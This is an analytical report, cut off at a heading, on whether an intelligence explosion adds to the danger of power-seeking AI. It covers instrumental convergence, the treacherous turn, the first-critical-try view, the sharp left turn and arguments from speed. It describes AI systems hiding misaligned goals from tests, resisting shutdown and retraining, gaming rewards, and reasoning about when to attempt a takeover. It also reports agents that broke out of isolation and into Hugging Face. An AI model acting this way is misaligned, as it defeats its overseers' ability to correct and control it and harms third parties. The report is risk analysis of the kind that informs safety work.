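# Whether power-seeking AI is more dangerous when an intelligence explosion makes it superhuman

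## The question and its terms

Power-seeking, in discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), means that a system acquires resources, influence or protection from shutdown beyond what its operators intend. An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. Power-seeking could be dangerous in systems no cleverer than people, and an explosion could happen without any power-seeking. Writers on AI risk often treat the two together because an explosion could produce systems far more capable than any person, and people might find it very hard to stop such a system from taking power. The question is how much the explosion adds to the danger, and which part of the explosion adds it.

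### Power-seeking, misalignment and instrumental convergence

Suppose a company builds an AI system whose only goal is to prove mathematical theorems. Its developers have not told it to pursue money, but money would help it. *Artificial Intelligence*, a philosophical survey of arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), points out that such a system could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers to search for proofs. Staying on and keeping its present goal would also be useful to the system, because it would prove no more theorems if its operators switched it off or retrained it to write advertising copy. All of this would be true even if the system had no malice and did not value power for its own sake.

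Instrumental convergence is the thesis that certain subgoals serve a wide variety of final goals, such as proving theorems, making profits or winning at chess. Building on earlier lists by Nick Bostrom and Steve Omohundro, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives five such subgoals: self-preservation, protecting one's goals from change, improving one's own cognition, developing technology and acquiring resources. He defines power, roughly, as whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective in a given environment. Power is unsurprisingly useful on this definition, but whether a given system would seek it for that reason is an open question.

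Carlsmith treats this as an empirical matter and attaches conditions. The system must make plans in pursuit of objectives, and its model of the world must be good enough to represent the consequences of having more computing power or resisting shutdown. A theorem-prover whose model contains only symbols and rules of inference cannot plan to rent a server, even if one would help. A small experiment illustrates the mechanism. OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable blocks and ramps, rewarding one team only for staying hidden and the other only for finding the hiders. Both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could reach them. Carlsmith concedes that it is unclear how much planning these agents did, and that the researchers were not trying to discourage the behaviour.

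The thesis has exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to do nothing, which has no use for resources. Peter Salib, whom Bales and colleagues discuss, doubts that self-improvement belongs on the list, because an AI system that cannot control the goals of its improved successor has a reason not to build one. Ben Goertzel makes a more fundamental objection, that safety depends on which goals future systems will actually have. Those goals will come from human intentions, training data and technical limits, so a claim about goals in general could be true and still be a poor guide to the systems people build. Bales and colleagues think both sides should say more about the goals that real systems are likely to have, which seems right. Several researchers have also tried to prove parts of the thesis formally.

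A system is misaligned when its goals or behaviour conflict with what its developers intend. Carlsmith uses a slightly narrower definition, which covers only unintended behaviour that comes from a problem with the system's objectives. A misaligned system in this sense is more like an employee who steals from the firm than one who gives a bad presentation. A trading system that aims to make money but buys the wrong stock would not count, because its objective is fine and it failed through incompetence.

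Misalignment can arise from ordinary training. In reinforcement learning, developers let a system try a task, score the result and adjust the system towards higher scores. They may score the wrong thing. One system, rewarded for points in a boat-racing game, steered in circles to collect points instead of winning the race. Even with a sensible score, a system may learn a goal that produces the right behaviour in training but the wrong behaviour elsewhere. Bales and colleagues cite a system that learned to gather shields while avoiding monsters, and kept gathering shields where there were no monsters.

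Misalignment often isn't dangerous, and it wasn't in the cases of the boat and the shield-gatherer. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, in certain storms, sends electricity to only one. The other town may suffer badly, but the operators can find and repair the fault because the system does nothing to acquire more computers or to stop them from overriding it. If it had hidden the fault, or copied itself to machines beyond their reach, they would have to fix the problem while the system worked against them. This is why power-seeking gets so much attention among the many ways AI can go wrong.

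An AI system does not have to be superhuman to behave in this way. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe an incident in which OpenAI gave cybersecurity tests to roughly 1,200 of its own agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) and intended each to work in isolation. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained internet access that nobody had authorised and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People eventually found out, but a more capable group of agents might have been harder to detect.

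### From Good's machine to the present definition

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

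Quotations usually stop there, but the full sentence, as given in a Gizmodo article on Good, adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". So the idea included the problem of control from the start. Good did not oppose building such a machine. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

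Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the missing steps. If people can design a machine more intelligent than themselves, that machine is better at design than they are, so it can design something more intelligent than itself. If each new machine does the same, the result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines. Chalmers distinguishes three levels: human-level AI, AI beyond the most intelligent human, and superintelligence, which he places at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. He argues that each level will lead to the next "absent defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to build further ones, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision to stop.

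The last step requires gains in intelligence to keep producing proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligence. If each gain is smaller than the one before, the sequence may stall not far above the human level, even if each system can design a better successor. Bales and colleagues find neither the defenders nor the critics of this assumption fully convincing. They also question whether it makes sense, since proportionate gains presuppose that intelligence comes in amounts one can multiply. Perhaps we can say only that one system is more intelligent than another, not how many times more.

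The meaning of "intelligence explosion" has shifted since Good, who described machines ending up far more intelligent than people but didn't say how long that would take. Chalmers's 2010 argument holds even if each step beyond human-level AI takes decades, though he thinks years would not be an unreasonable guess. In a later reply to commentators, he included speed in the definition, describing a rapid increase to superintelligence. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, define the explosion by pace alone, as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that fits years of progress into months or less. They expect superhuman systems to result but don't make them part of the definition. Machines that designed better machines over fifty years could thus meet Good's description but not theirs, while progress that sped up enormously and then stopped at roughly the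 human level would meet only theirs.

(Chalmers also discusses a "speed explosion", which is something else again. It concerns how fast computers run, with faster machines designing still faster ones in less and less time. A system can think quickly and still have taken decades to develop.)

Recursive self-improvement is when AI systems improve themselves or build better successors, which then do the same. Carlsmith uses the phrase only for a single system that works on itself. A successor is an AI system that an earlier AI system designed or trained, wholly or in large part. A software-driven intelligence explosion comes from better algorithms, data and code, without more or better chips. Chan and colleagues focus on this kind because a company can use improved software in the next round of research almost at once, while new chips and data centres take years to build.

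A superhuman system is one much more capable than the best humans at most tasks that matter for gaining influence, such as persuasion, strategy, hacking and scientific research. A system can be superhuman at mathematics and still fall well short of this definition. Chan and colleagues note that AI could become superhuman in a few domains long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond.

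### Two arguments and the link between them

Bales and colleagues present two arguments for catastrophic risk and keep them apart. The Problem of Power-Seeking consists of answers to four questions.

AI systems would seek power because of instrumental convergence. They might get it by being "supercapable", that is, far better than people at tasks useful for gaining power. But software is easy to copy, so they might also succeed through numbers, and people might hand them power, as when a military gives AI control of its drones. The result would be catastrophic because the systems would compete with people for resources and influence, and might disempower people to prevent interference. Some developers would deploy such systems because they did not take the danger seriously, and others because they felt pressure from competitors. A system might also appear safe during development and become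 dangerous only once it was in use.

Their other argument rests on the Singularity Hypothesis, which is that once AI systems can contribute to AI research, a period of rapid recursive improvement will follow. This claim is about the growth of capability and by itself has no bearing on what the resulting systems would try to do.

The arguments connect in two ways. A misaligned system might start the recursive process because greater capability would serve its goals, which would make the explosion a result of power-seeking. Or people might start the process for commercial or military reasons and end up with misaligned, supercapable systems. The explosion would then cause power-seeking, or at least its success.

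Neither argument entails the other. Power-seeking AI could succeed through numbers or delegated authority even if AI never improved very fast. An explosion could produce systems that share their developers' aims, or systems with no goals of the relevant sort, which Eric Drexler has argued are both possible and desirable. The argument from an explosion to catastrophe needs a further premise, that becoming extremely capable would not correct an AI's bad goals. The usual support is the Orthogonality Thesis, which holds that almost any final goal can be combined with any level of intelligence. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon reply that a truly general intelligence would reflect on its goals and revise the incoherent or unethical ones. Bales and colleagues answer that many intelligent people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without examining their goals in this way. That is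 a fair answer, but it shows only that intelligence doesn't guarantee good aims, not how often highly intelligent AI systems would have bad ones.

The intelligence explosion enters the case for catastrophe mainly in explaining how AI systems could get power. If the Singularity Hypothesis is true, it gives one reason to expect supercapable systems. But equally capable systems could also arrive after sixty years of steady human research, so this part of the link doesn't depend on how quickly they arrive.

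### Height, speed and origin

Describing a system as the superhuman product of an intelligence explosion implies that it is very capable, that it became so quickly, and that AI systems did much of the building. Some of these claims can be true without the others. Carlsmith distinguishes five things that people conflate under the name "take-off", the passage from some lower level of AI capability to a much higher and riskier one, and he notes that a take-off can be fast without any feedback loop in which AI improves AI. For example, developers might already own far more computing hardware than their software can exploit, so that one good idea greatly increases capability at once. Feedback loops can also fade without making progress very fast.

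Each claim implies a different comparison. The one for height is between a human-level system and a superhuman one with the same goals, both built by human engineers and both arriving after the same number of years of preparation. The only difference is in the systems themselves, since the superhuman one can conceal more, persuade better and find more ways past a defence.

Comparing two histories of the same superhuman system isolates the effect of speed. In one, AI capability takes thirty years to reach the system's level, and in the other it takes six months. Because the system is identical, any difference in danger comes from the world around it: how long people have studied weaker models, what defences they have built, and whether the law has adapted.

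The comparison for origin holds the level of capability and the timetable fixed, and varies whether people or AI systems do the building. Chan and colleagues worry that people who take less part in AI research will lose the opportunities and expertise they need to find and fix problems, and that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors. A fast explosion would make these problems worse, but they could also arise slowly, in a company that let AI run its research for twenty years and stopped checking the work.

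Many arguments about intelligence explosions change height, speed and origin at once. Their conclusions may well be true, but it is hard to tell which change they depend on, and so whether slowing AI progress would help much.

### The danger in factors

One can break the danger into four factors: the probability that a system seeks power, the probability that nobody notices and corrects it in time, the probability that it then succeeds, and the severity of the result. Each probability is conditional on the ones before it. This report defines success as a permanent loss of human control over the world and treats every such loss as equally bad, so only the product of the three probabilities matters for the comparison.

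The inputs below are arbitrary. They show how the arithmetic works, and nobody should take them for estimates.

| System | Seeks power | Not corrected in time | Succeeds | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.0015 |
| Superhuman, reached slowly | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.028 |
| Superhuman, reached quickly | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.056 |

The danger rises from 0.15% to 5.6%, a factor of about 37, even though the disposition to seek power is the same in every row. Height accounts for a factor of nearly 19. Most of that comes from a fourteenfold increase in the chance of success, and the rest from a modest drop in the chance of correction, because a cleverer system is better at hiding. Speed doubles the danger by shortening the time in which anyone could act.

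Height and speed add similar amounts to the danger in percentage points. Height adds 2.65, and speed, coming on top of it, adds 2.8. If speed also doubled the chance of missing the problem in the human-level case, from 0.3 to 0.6, the product would rise only from 0.0015 to 0.003, or by 0.15 of a percentage point. The same doubling adds almost nineteen times as much when the system is superhuman. Because the contributions multiply, how much of the danger is due to speed depends on how capable the system is.

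Holding the disposition at 0.1 assumes that neither height nor origin affects it. Carlsmith observes that most people will not devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. If the same holds for AI systems, a system that can take power easily may seek it where a weaker system with identical goals would not, and the 0.1 should rise with height. Origin could also raise it if misaligned systems pass their goals on to successors. Carlsmith stresses that the chance of success depends on the opposition, and a world with superhuman systems may include AI that people can trust to help with the defence.

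Real estimates of this risk are not much more stable than invented ones. In April 2021, Carlsmith split his argument into six premises, gave each a rough probability, and estimated about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. By May 2022, he had raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Most disagreement about intelligence explosions and power-seeking is over these inputs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others who think humans would get only one attempt put a misaligned superhuman system's chance of success so close to 1 that developers would have to get its goals right before running it. Others see speed as the main added danger, mainly because an explosion would take away the time needed for correction. Chan and colleagues supply much of the argument for this view. Carlsmith considers power-seeking dangerous even without an explosion, because sufficiently capable systems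 could disempower humanity even if progress were gradual and no single system were far ahead of the rest. Sceptics such as the philosopher David Thorstad think the combined danger is small or wrongly described. Thorstad thinks so because he sees no good reason to expect the runaway growth in capability on which it depends.

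## The view that humans would get only one attempt

The most pessimistic writers on AI risk think people could not make superhuman systems safe by trial and error, because the first serious error would kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defend this view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

MIRI's *The Problem*, a shorter essay independent of the book, makes much the same argument. It argues that nothing makes AI stop at the human level. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, began with no knowledge of the game and surpassed every human player within three days. A system that can finish long, difficult tasks must also keep pursuing its objective when something gets in the way, including operators who try to retrain it or shut it down, just as a chess program keeps trying to win whatever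 its opponent does. Developers cannot choose the objective directly, because they train on behaviour and do not know what goals this has produced. If the goals are wrong and the system is far more capable than people, it will take resources that people need to live, and people will be unable to stop it. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments act aggressively and soon.

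A reader could accept most of this and still expect developers to find and fix wrong goals in early systems. A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the book's thesis unproven partly because it depends on what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The claim that people get only one attempt is meant to answer this objection, and the argument for it starts with a reason to distrust good behaviour in AI systems.

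### The treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines several decades in which AI becomes safer as it becomes smarter. Driverless vehicles crash less often and military robots hit fewer civilians. Researchers then test a more general system in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and it behaves better as they make it more intelligent. When they release it, it destroys them. The earlier systems became safer because their failures came from bad judgement, which greater intelligence corrects, but it does not correct a bad goal.

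Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for a case where an AI system cooperates while it is weak and then, once it is strong enough, acts on its own goals without warning. A misaligned system could do this out of ordinary prudence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it values a successful takeover at 100, getting caught and retrained at 0, and continuing to work under human control at 20. It does best to attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 20%. It would therefore behave well with a 1% chance and attack with a 90% chance, even though its goal hadn't changed.

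*Treacherous Turn*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum website, distinguishes the ability to take things by force from the ability to resist shutdown or a change of goals. An AI may well gain the ability to resist first. A system with copies on hidden servers, for example, might be unable to rule the world but still be very hard to retrain. If it values a successful takeover at 100 and not trying at 20, it needs a 20% chance of success to justify an attempt when failure would leave it with 0, but only about 6% when failure would leave it with 15.

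Good behaviour is therefore poor evidence of good goals. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a new system is misaligned, and that an aligned system always passes their tests. If a misaligned system would fail half the time, a pass lowers that chance to about 5%. If it would recognise the tests and pass 99% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to 9.9%, and more tests of the same kind would hardly reduce it further. MIRI remarks that even fairly unintelligent people can lie low until they have an opportunity. It expects the first AI systems that try this to do it badly, which may lead observers to think the behaviour is harmless.

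A system might conceal its intentions even if doing so won't help it survive. Bostrom describes one that expects its developers to give its replacement a similar goal. It might malfunction in an interesting way, so that the engineers who examine it think they have learned something and trust the next system more. In another of his examples, a system whose goal is to make its sponsor happy gives helpful answers and earns money, and only later realises that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Nobody could have found this plan earlier because the system hadn't yet formed it.

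The speed of the rise affects whether people get a warning. If capability rises slowly, some system may have a 25% chance of success long before any has a 90% chance. In the example above, that system would attack and probably fail. If one version has a 1% chance and the next has a 90% chance, nobody sees a failed attempt. But a slow rise gives this warning only if the systems are impatient. A system has a reason to wait if it expects that it, or a successor with the same goals, will be stronger later. Waiting would be less attractive if systems were often replaced by ones with different goals.

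### The first critical try

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) writes that people must get alignment, the work of preventing misalignment, right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system that would kill everyone if it were misaligned. If they failed, nobody would survive to learn from the mistake. He thinks people would solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, and that they could learn a great deal from weaker systems.

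In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the problem as a gap between two conditions. In the Before condition, the AI cannot kill everyone or successfully resist attempts to change its goals, and in the After condition it can. Developers can test their methods only Before, but the methods have to work After. Similarly, you might test whether to make your co-worker Bob dictator of your country by first making him mock dictator of your town. Bob would know that the townspeople were watching and could beat him up, so the test would show how he behaves under those conditions but little about what he would do with an army.

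One proposed test is to deceive an AI into thinking it can take over and see what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI people can fool in this way is less capable than the kind they are worried about. An AI that has been told about a weapon is also in a different position from one that has built the weapon and understands it in detail. A good enough theory of how AI systems think could let people predict the real case from the fake one, but that prediction would itself be untested. Yudkowsky and Soares raise the same objection to plans for several superintelligences to police one another, since people would get only one chance to find out whether the arrangement worked.

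Some problems may not appear Before at all. Yudkowsky's example is a system that deliberately looks more aligned than it is. If we know nothing else and guess that this problem is about average in how early it appears, then around half of the problems of superintelligence would first appear after it, when systems are already deceiving the people who study them. This is only a guess, but it shows why a long list of solved problems might not reassure him.

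The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, objects that the book divides a continuous process in two. He expects capabilities to grow gradually, with different skills passing the human level at different times. In the analogy of making Bob dictator, Bob would first become mayor of a real town and then governor of a province. Barak finds it very unlikely that Bob would hide his intentions perfectly throughout while still making mistakes at everything else. Developers would therefore see increasingly large failures. They might ignore them, but they would still have had many attempts to get it right.

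One participant in the discussion of Barak's review replied that methods must still carry over from Before to After even if the transition is continuous. That seems right, but it doesn't show that they will fail to carry over. In another copy of the discussion, a participant quotes the observation that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer the example of Newtonian mechanics, which succeeded in a thousand domains but would misdirect a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light. One of the few early signs of its limits was a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Neither example shows whether methods for AI will carry over. The argument establishes that Before and After differ, but the near-certainty of disaster depends on a further claim about how much they differ.

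Faster progress widens the gap between the newest AI system and the last one researchers understood. Suppose they need six months to understand a new system. If AI takes thirty years to become superhuman at a steady pace, that gap is only a sixtieth of the total progress. If AI becomes superhuman in six months, researchers by then understand only the system they started with, and AI systems may have redesigned everything since. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the internals of a smarter successor are likely to differ from those of the AI that people studied. One commenter on *The Problem* thinks that three years of work with near-human systems, before any was obviously superintelligent, would make a takeover about three times less likely.

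More time would not remove the difficulty completely. Another participant in the discussion of Barak's review supposes that AI systems above some level of capability can reliably hide bad goals, and that takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level. Researchers could then catch and study only the unskilled liars, which may differ in important ways from the skilled ones. If capability rose slowly, researchers would have longer to study the unskilled liars but still couldn't study the skilled ones.

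Perhaps people needn't align superhuman AI themselves. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that AI systems about as capable as the best human researchers could align a slightly stronger successor, which could align the next. Ten thousand of them running at ten times human speed might do more alignment research in months than the whole field has done so far, so a fast explosion would speed up safety research too. MIRI considers such plans unsound because the first AI researchers might be misaligned. Even if they are trustworthy, every later system also has to keep good goals. If there were twenty handovers, each with an independent 95% chance of preserving good goals, all of them would succeed only about 36% of the time. Better checking at each step would improve the odds, and so would the ability to go back a step.

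### The sharp left turn

In the cases discussed so far, the system has bad goals from the start and either hides them or has not yet worked out how best to serve them. Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), worries about systems whose good behaviour is sincere but limited in scope. He expects that at some point an AI system will start to work well in domains far from its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and that whatever kept its behaviour acceptable will not extend to them. He calls this a "sharp left turn".

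He imagines a company, OpenMind, that trains its systems in video games and simulations. The systems follow instructions given in English, let designated characters remove them from a game, and answer moral questions well. The company concludes that alignment is easy. Then one system becomes much more generally capable. Its training not to dismiss bad news still works, because accurate beliefs are useful everywhere, but its training to accept shutdown fails, because shutdown now conflicts with almost anything it might want to achieve in the wider world.

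According to Soares, the difference arises because many training tasks teach the same general lessons about accurate and useful thinking, so systems trained in different ways end up with similar capabilities. Those lessons don't determine what a system uses its capabilities for, and nothing comparable pulls its goals towards the ones its developers want.

His main example is human evolution. Natural selection gave our ancestors hunger and sexual desire because these helped them pass on their genes. When people became able to reason about genetic fitness, they didn't adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms. They also rapidly outdid other animals at many things evolution had never specifically prepared them for, including flight.

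In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope argues that the analogy with human evolution fails. Evolution shaped human minds only indirectly, by selecting genes that set up the brain's learning rules and rewards, and each person then learned within one lifetime. For most of history, nearly all of that learning was lost when the person died. The leap came when culture let people pass it on, so that knowledge could build up far faster than genes could change. AI developers train a system's behaviour directly, and their systems already learn from humanity's accumulated writing, so they don't have the same bottleneck to remove. Pope also disputes the lesson about goals, because people who like ice cream grew up with it and were not trained in the ancestral environment and then moved to a modern one.

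Soares listed the objection from culture in his 2022 post but declined to argue the point there. His defenders can say that evolution only illustrates a claim about what training does and does not determine. MIRI concedes that modern training is less random than natural selection, but thinks it likewise finds simple solutions first and builds on them, and so would produce goals that only correlate with the intended ones. I find this only a partial answer. Pope's argument seriously weakens evolution as evidence for a sudden leap. It gives less reason to think that training on behaviour instils the right goals, but without the analogy Soares's claim rests mostly on theory. Developers can also foresee problems and change their methods, which evolution could not, and Soares grants that this improves their chances.

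Steven Byrnes, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, sets out the opposite thesis, that alignment generalises further than capabilities, and thinks part of the dispute comes from different assumptions about how closely people supervise the AI. This is plausible. When people must approve the experiments an AI proposes, they correct it as it enters a new field. If the AI runs its own laboratory, the results will correct its mistakes about chemistry but not its goals. Byrnes still ends up mostly pessimistic.

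### What depends on speed, and what would count against the view

Much of the argument depends only on AI becoming very capable, however that happens. A misaligned system has a reason to hide while it would lose a fight, whether that period lasts a week or forty years, and there is always a first system that could win. Soares says his left turn does not require recursive self-improvement, since people surpassed other animals without redesigning their own brains. It does require capability to spread into new domains faster than developers can correct the system's goals, and an intelligence explosion is one way that could happen. In Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier traces much of the book to an older story, told mostly between 2005 and 2008, that depends much more on an intelligence explosion because the explosion itself warps an AI's values beyond recognition.

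Yudkowsky treats the time limit and the lack of retries as separate difficulties, and thinks either would be a grave threat by itself. His time limit comes mainly from competition. He expects five other developers to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first, so a careful company cannot solve the problem by building only weak systems. An intelligence explosion would shorten the time further. On this view, slowing AI down would help, but developers would still have to succeed on the first critical try.

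Barak complains that no success with present systems would change the authors' minds, because all of it comes from Before. Soares partly accepts this. He says in advance that correct answers to moral questions are not much evidence either way, and he admits that sceptics of his model are likely to remain sceptical until it is too late. He would reconsider if researchers gained a technical understanding of intelligence that undermined his model, or if AI passed certain capability thresholds without a left turn, though he can't say exactly which ones. One participant in the discussion of Barak's review would be somewhat more hopeful if models almost never failed safety tests they were capable of passing, or if researchers could fully explain how GPT-2 Small works, a tiny language model by current standards.

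Visible failures also provide some evidence. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and caused harm that people could discover and survive, which is roughly what Barak's view predicts. But those agents had no realistic chance of taking over the world, so the episode provides little evidence about a system that would wait until it had one. Successful predictions would be better evidence. If researchers could study one generation of systems and correctly predict how the next would behave when it gained options its predecessor lacked, and could do this several times in a row, the claim that nothing learned Before carries over would become much harder to believe.

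## The view that speed is the main added danger

Yudkowsky and Soares think the main problem is that people cannot practise on a system able to kill everyone. Other, less pessimistic researchers think developers could learn enough from weaker systems to make stronger ones safe, if they had time to absorb each lesson before the next system arrived. On this view, an intelligence explosion is dangerous mainly because it takes that time away.

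### Why it matters that some things cannot be hurried

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, written for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to produce a century of technological progress in a few years. That speed could do harm because people would go on thinking and talking at their usual rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse grant that if every historical process ran ten times faster, the same events would simply happen sooner.

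To show what this would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 had arrived within ten years and events had sped up to match. The Manhattan Project would have begun in October 1926, and the first bomb would have fallen on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. The effect would be much the same if technology had advanced at its real pace but everyone had been awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a 24-hour deadline would have led to a different and much riskier course.

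Institutions have their own timetables. The US Food and Drug Administration has to announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, and even during the COVID emergency it held the meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. MacAskill and Moorhouse say only that faster progress would create distinctive problems, including an AI takeover and a human takeover. They do not conclude that it would be worse overall, so they support a premise of the speed view more than the view itself.

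Toby Ord applies the same reasoning to AI in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Most of his paper is about the mathematics of growth, but he begins with reasons for concern. The first is that recursive self-improvement would probably speed up the processes that create risk more than the ones that reduce it. Capability could outrun safety research, deliberation inside the company, and society's ability to understand what was happening. Chan and colleagues give an example from biology. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. In computer security, attack and defence might keep pace, although slow organisations could still hold defenders back.

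As an invented example, suppose it would take five years at today's pace to make a certain system safe, with four years for research and one for testing and public decisions that AI can't speed up. The system is also five years away, so people finish just in time. Now suppose AI makes all research ten times faster. The system arrives after six months. The safety research takes about five months, but the testing and decisions still take a year, so people finish almost eleven months late. Even if the safety research took no time, they would be six months late. The argument therefore depends only on there being some necessary work that AI can't speed up, not on AI being worse at safety research than at capability research.

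### Fewer lessons, less expertise and wider leads

Ord also expects larger jumps in capability from one release to the next, which would leave society no chance to learn from the harm caused by moderately powerful systems. If a developer releases a new model every four months and progress becomes ten times faster, each release will contain forty months of progress at the old pace, and the public will see one new system instead of ten. A flaw that would have caused a small accident in the third of those ten may now first appear in a system that can do far more damage. The developer could instead release models ten times as often, but then people would have only twelve days to learn about each one.

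People may also become worse at finding faults because they do less of the research. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, where AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development that AI did with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic made these measurements itself, but the upward trend is hard to doubt, and engineers who rarely write or read the code will understand it less well.

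AI researchers could also come to far outnumber the people supervising them. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI matched top researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer would already have enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of them. Leading companies employ thousands of people. If 2,000 people supervised two million AI researchers, each person would have less than thirty seconds per working day to check each one's work. The supervisors would have to check samples or rely on other AI systems, and Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem.

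Automation causes much of this loss by itself. Chan and colleagues observe that recent generations of AI have become harder to oversee, which has happened without an intelligence explosion. Speed makes the loss harder to repair. If progress were slow, a company that found its staff no longer understood its training methods could spend two years rebuilding their knowledge. In an explosion, the methods would change many times before the staff finished.

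Ord is also concerned about the gap between the leading AI system and a rival a few months behind. If capability, on some measure, doubles every four months, a developer with a four-month lead has a system twice as capable as its rival's. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes it sixteen times as capable. Ord thinks the wider gap would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. If the leading system were misaligned, no other AI might be strong enough to stop it.

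A long lead can also be good for safety, because a developer two years ahead could stop for a year and still be in front. But an explosion widens the lead in capability without lengthening it in time. The developer in the example would be sixteen times ahead in capability, but could still spend only four months on caution before losing its lead.

The same gap would help people who seek power. Chan and colleagues argue that laws, rival states and branches of government keep power in check only while no party can vastly outthink the others. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and rivals who saw this coming might attack first. Someone with secret access to a leading system could use it to persuade key officials. In the longer run, a government that had automated its main functions would need the cooperation of fewer people. These dangers could arise even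 if every AI system did exactly what its users wanted. Chan and colleagues add that the spread of the technology to other developers could help preserve the balance of power.

### Paul Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center, helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI on people's judgements of its answers. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as having long believed that AI would take off relatively gradually and that people would make it safe. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (9 September 2026), Christiano wrote that a rapid acceleration could cause a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

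Christiano thinks AI could fully automate AI research within several months to several years, though he is extremely uncertain when. If the resulting feedback loop is strong enough, the six months after full automation could bring more algorithmic progress than the almost ten years since researchers developed the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. He thinks this would produce superintelligence. He also argues that developers train AI agents to get as much reward as possible, which could motivate the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. He says recent incidents suggest that this is more than a theoretical possibility.

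He writes that an intelligence explosion would make alignment technically harder and rapidly make failure more harmful. He put the risk of losing control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, and described these figures as subjective beliefs that don't come from a precise model.

It is less clear how much Christiano's underlying picture has changed. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds it remarkably close to what Christiano might have described in 2016, except for the timing. Christiano attributes his present view to the recent growth in capabilities and the continued difficulty of alignment. Someone could expect AI to improve gradually for many years and still think the last part, when AI does the research, might be very fast.

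By November Christiano was more worried. In an interview that Dwarkesh Patel published as *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said the risk of an AI takeover within a year looked more like 10% than 1%, and gave perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence in that time if developers did not slow down. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano's evidence included hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month. In the lecture series *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Christiano compared the chance of a takeover to a coin flip if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes the real chance is much lower because they will not do that.

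The difference between his coin-flip estimate and a lower one would reflect carelessness as well as speed, because developers who build AI in the quickest and easiest way also take fewer precautions. Estimates for a single year can also overstate the benefit of slowing down. If developers slow down and superintelligence arrives two years later, this year's risk falls even if the eventual risk stays the same. To know how much slowing would help, we would have to compare the risk over the whole period of development.

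Christiano also discussed the break-in at Hugging Face in his lectures. He thinks it followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. If he is right, the break-in was the kind of lesson from an intermediate system that Ord fears losing, because OpenAI's agents did enough damage to learn from and people were still able to study it.

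### Whether AI would speed up safety research too

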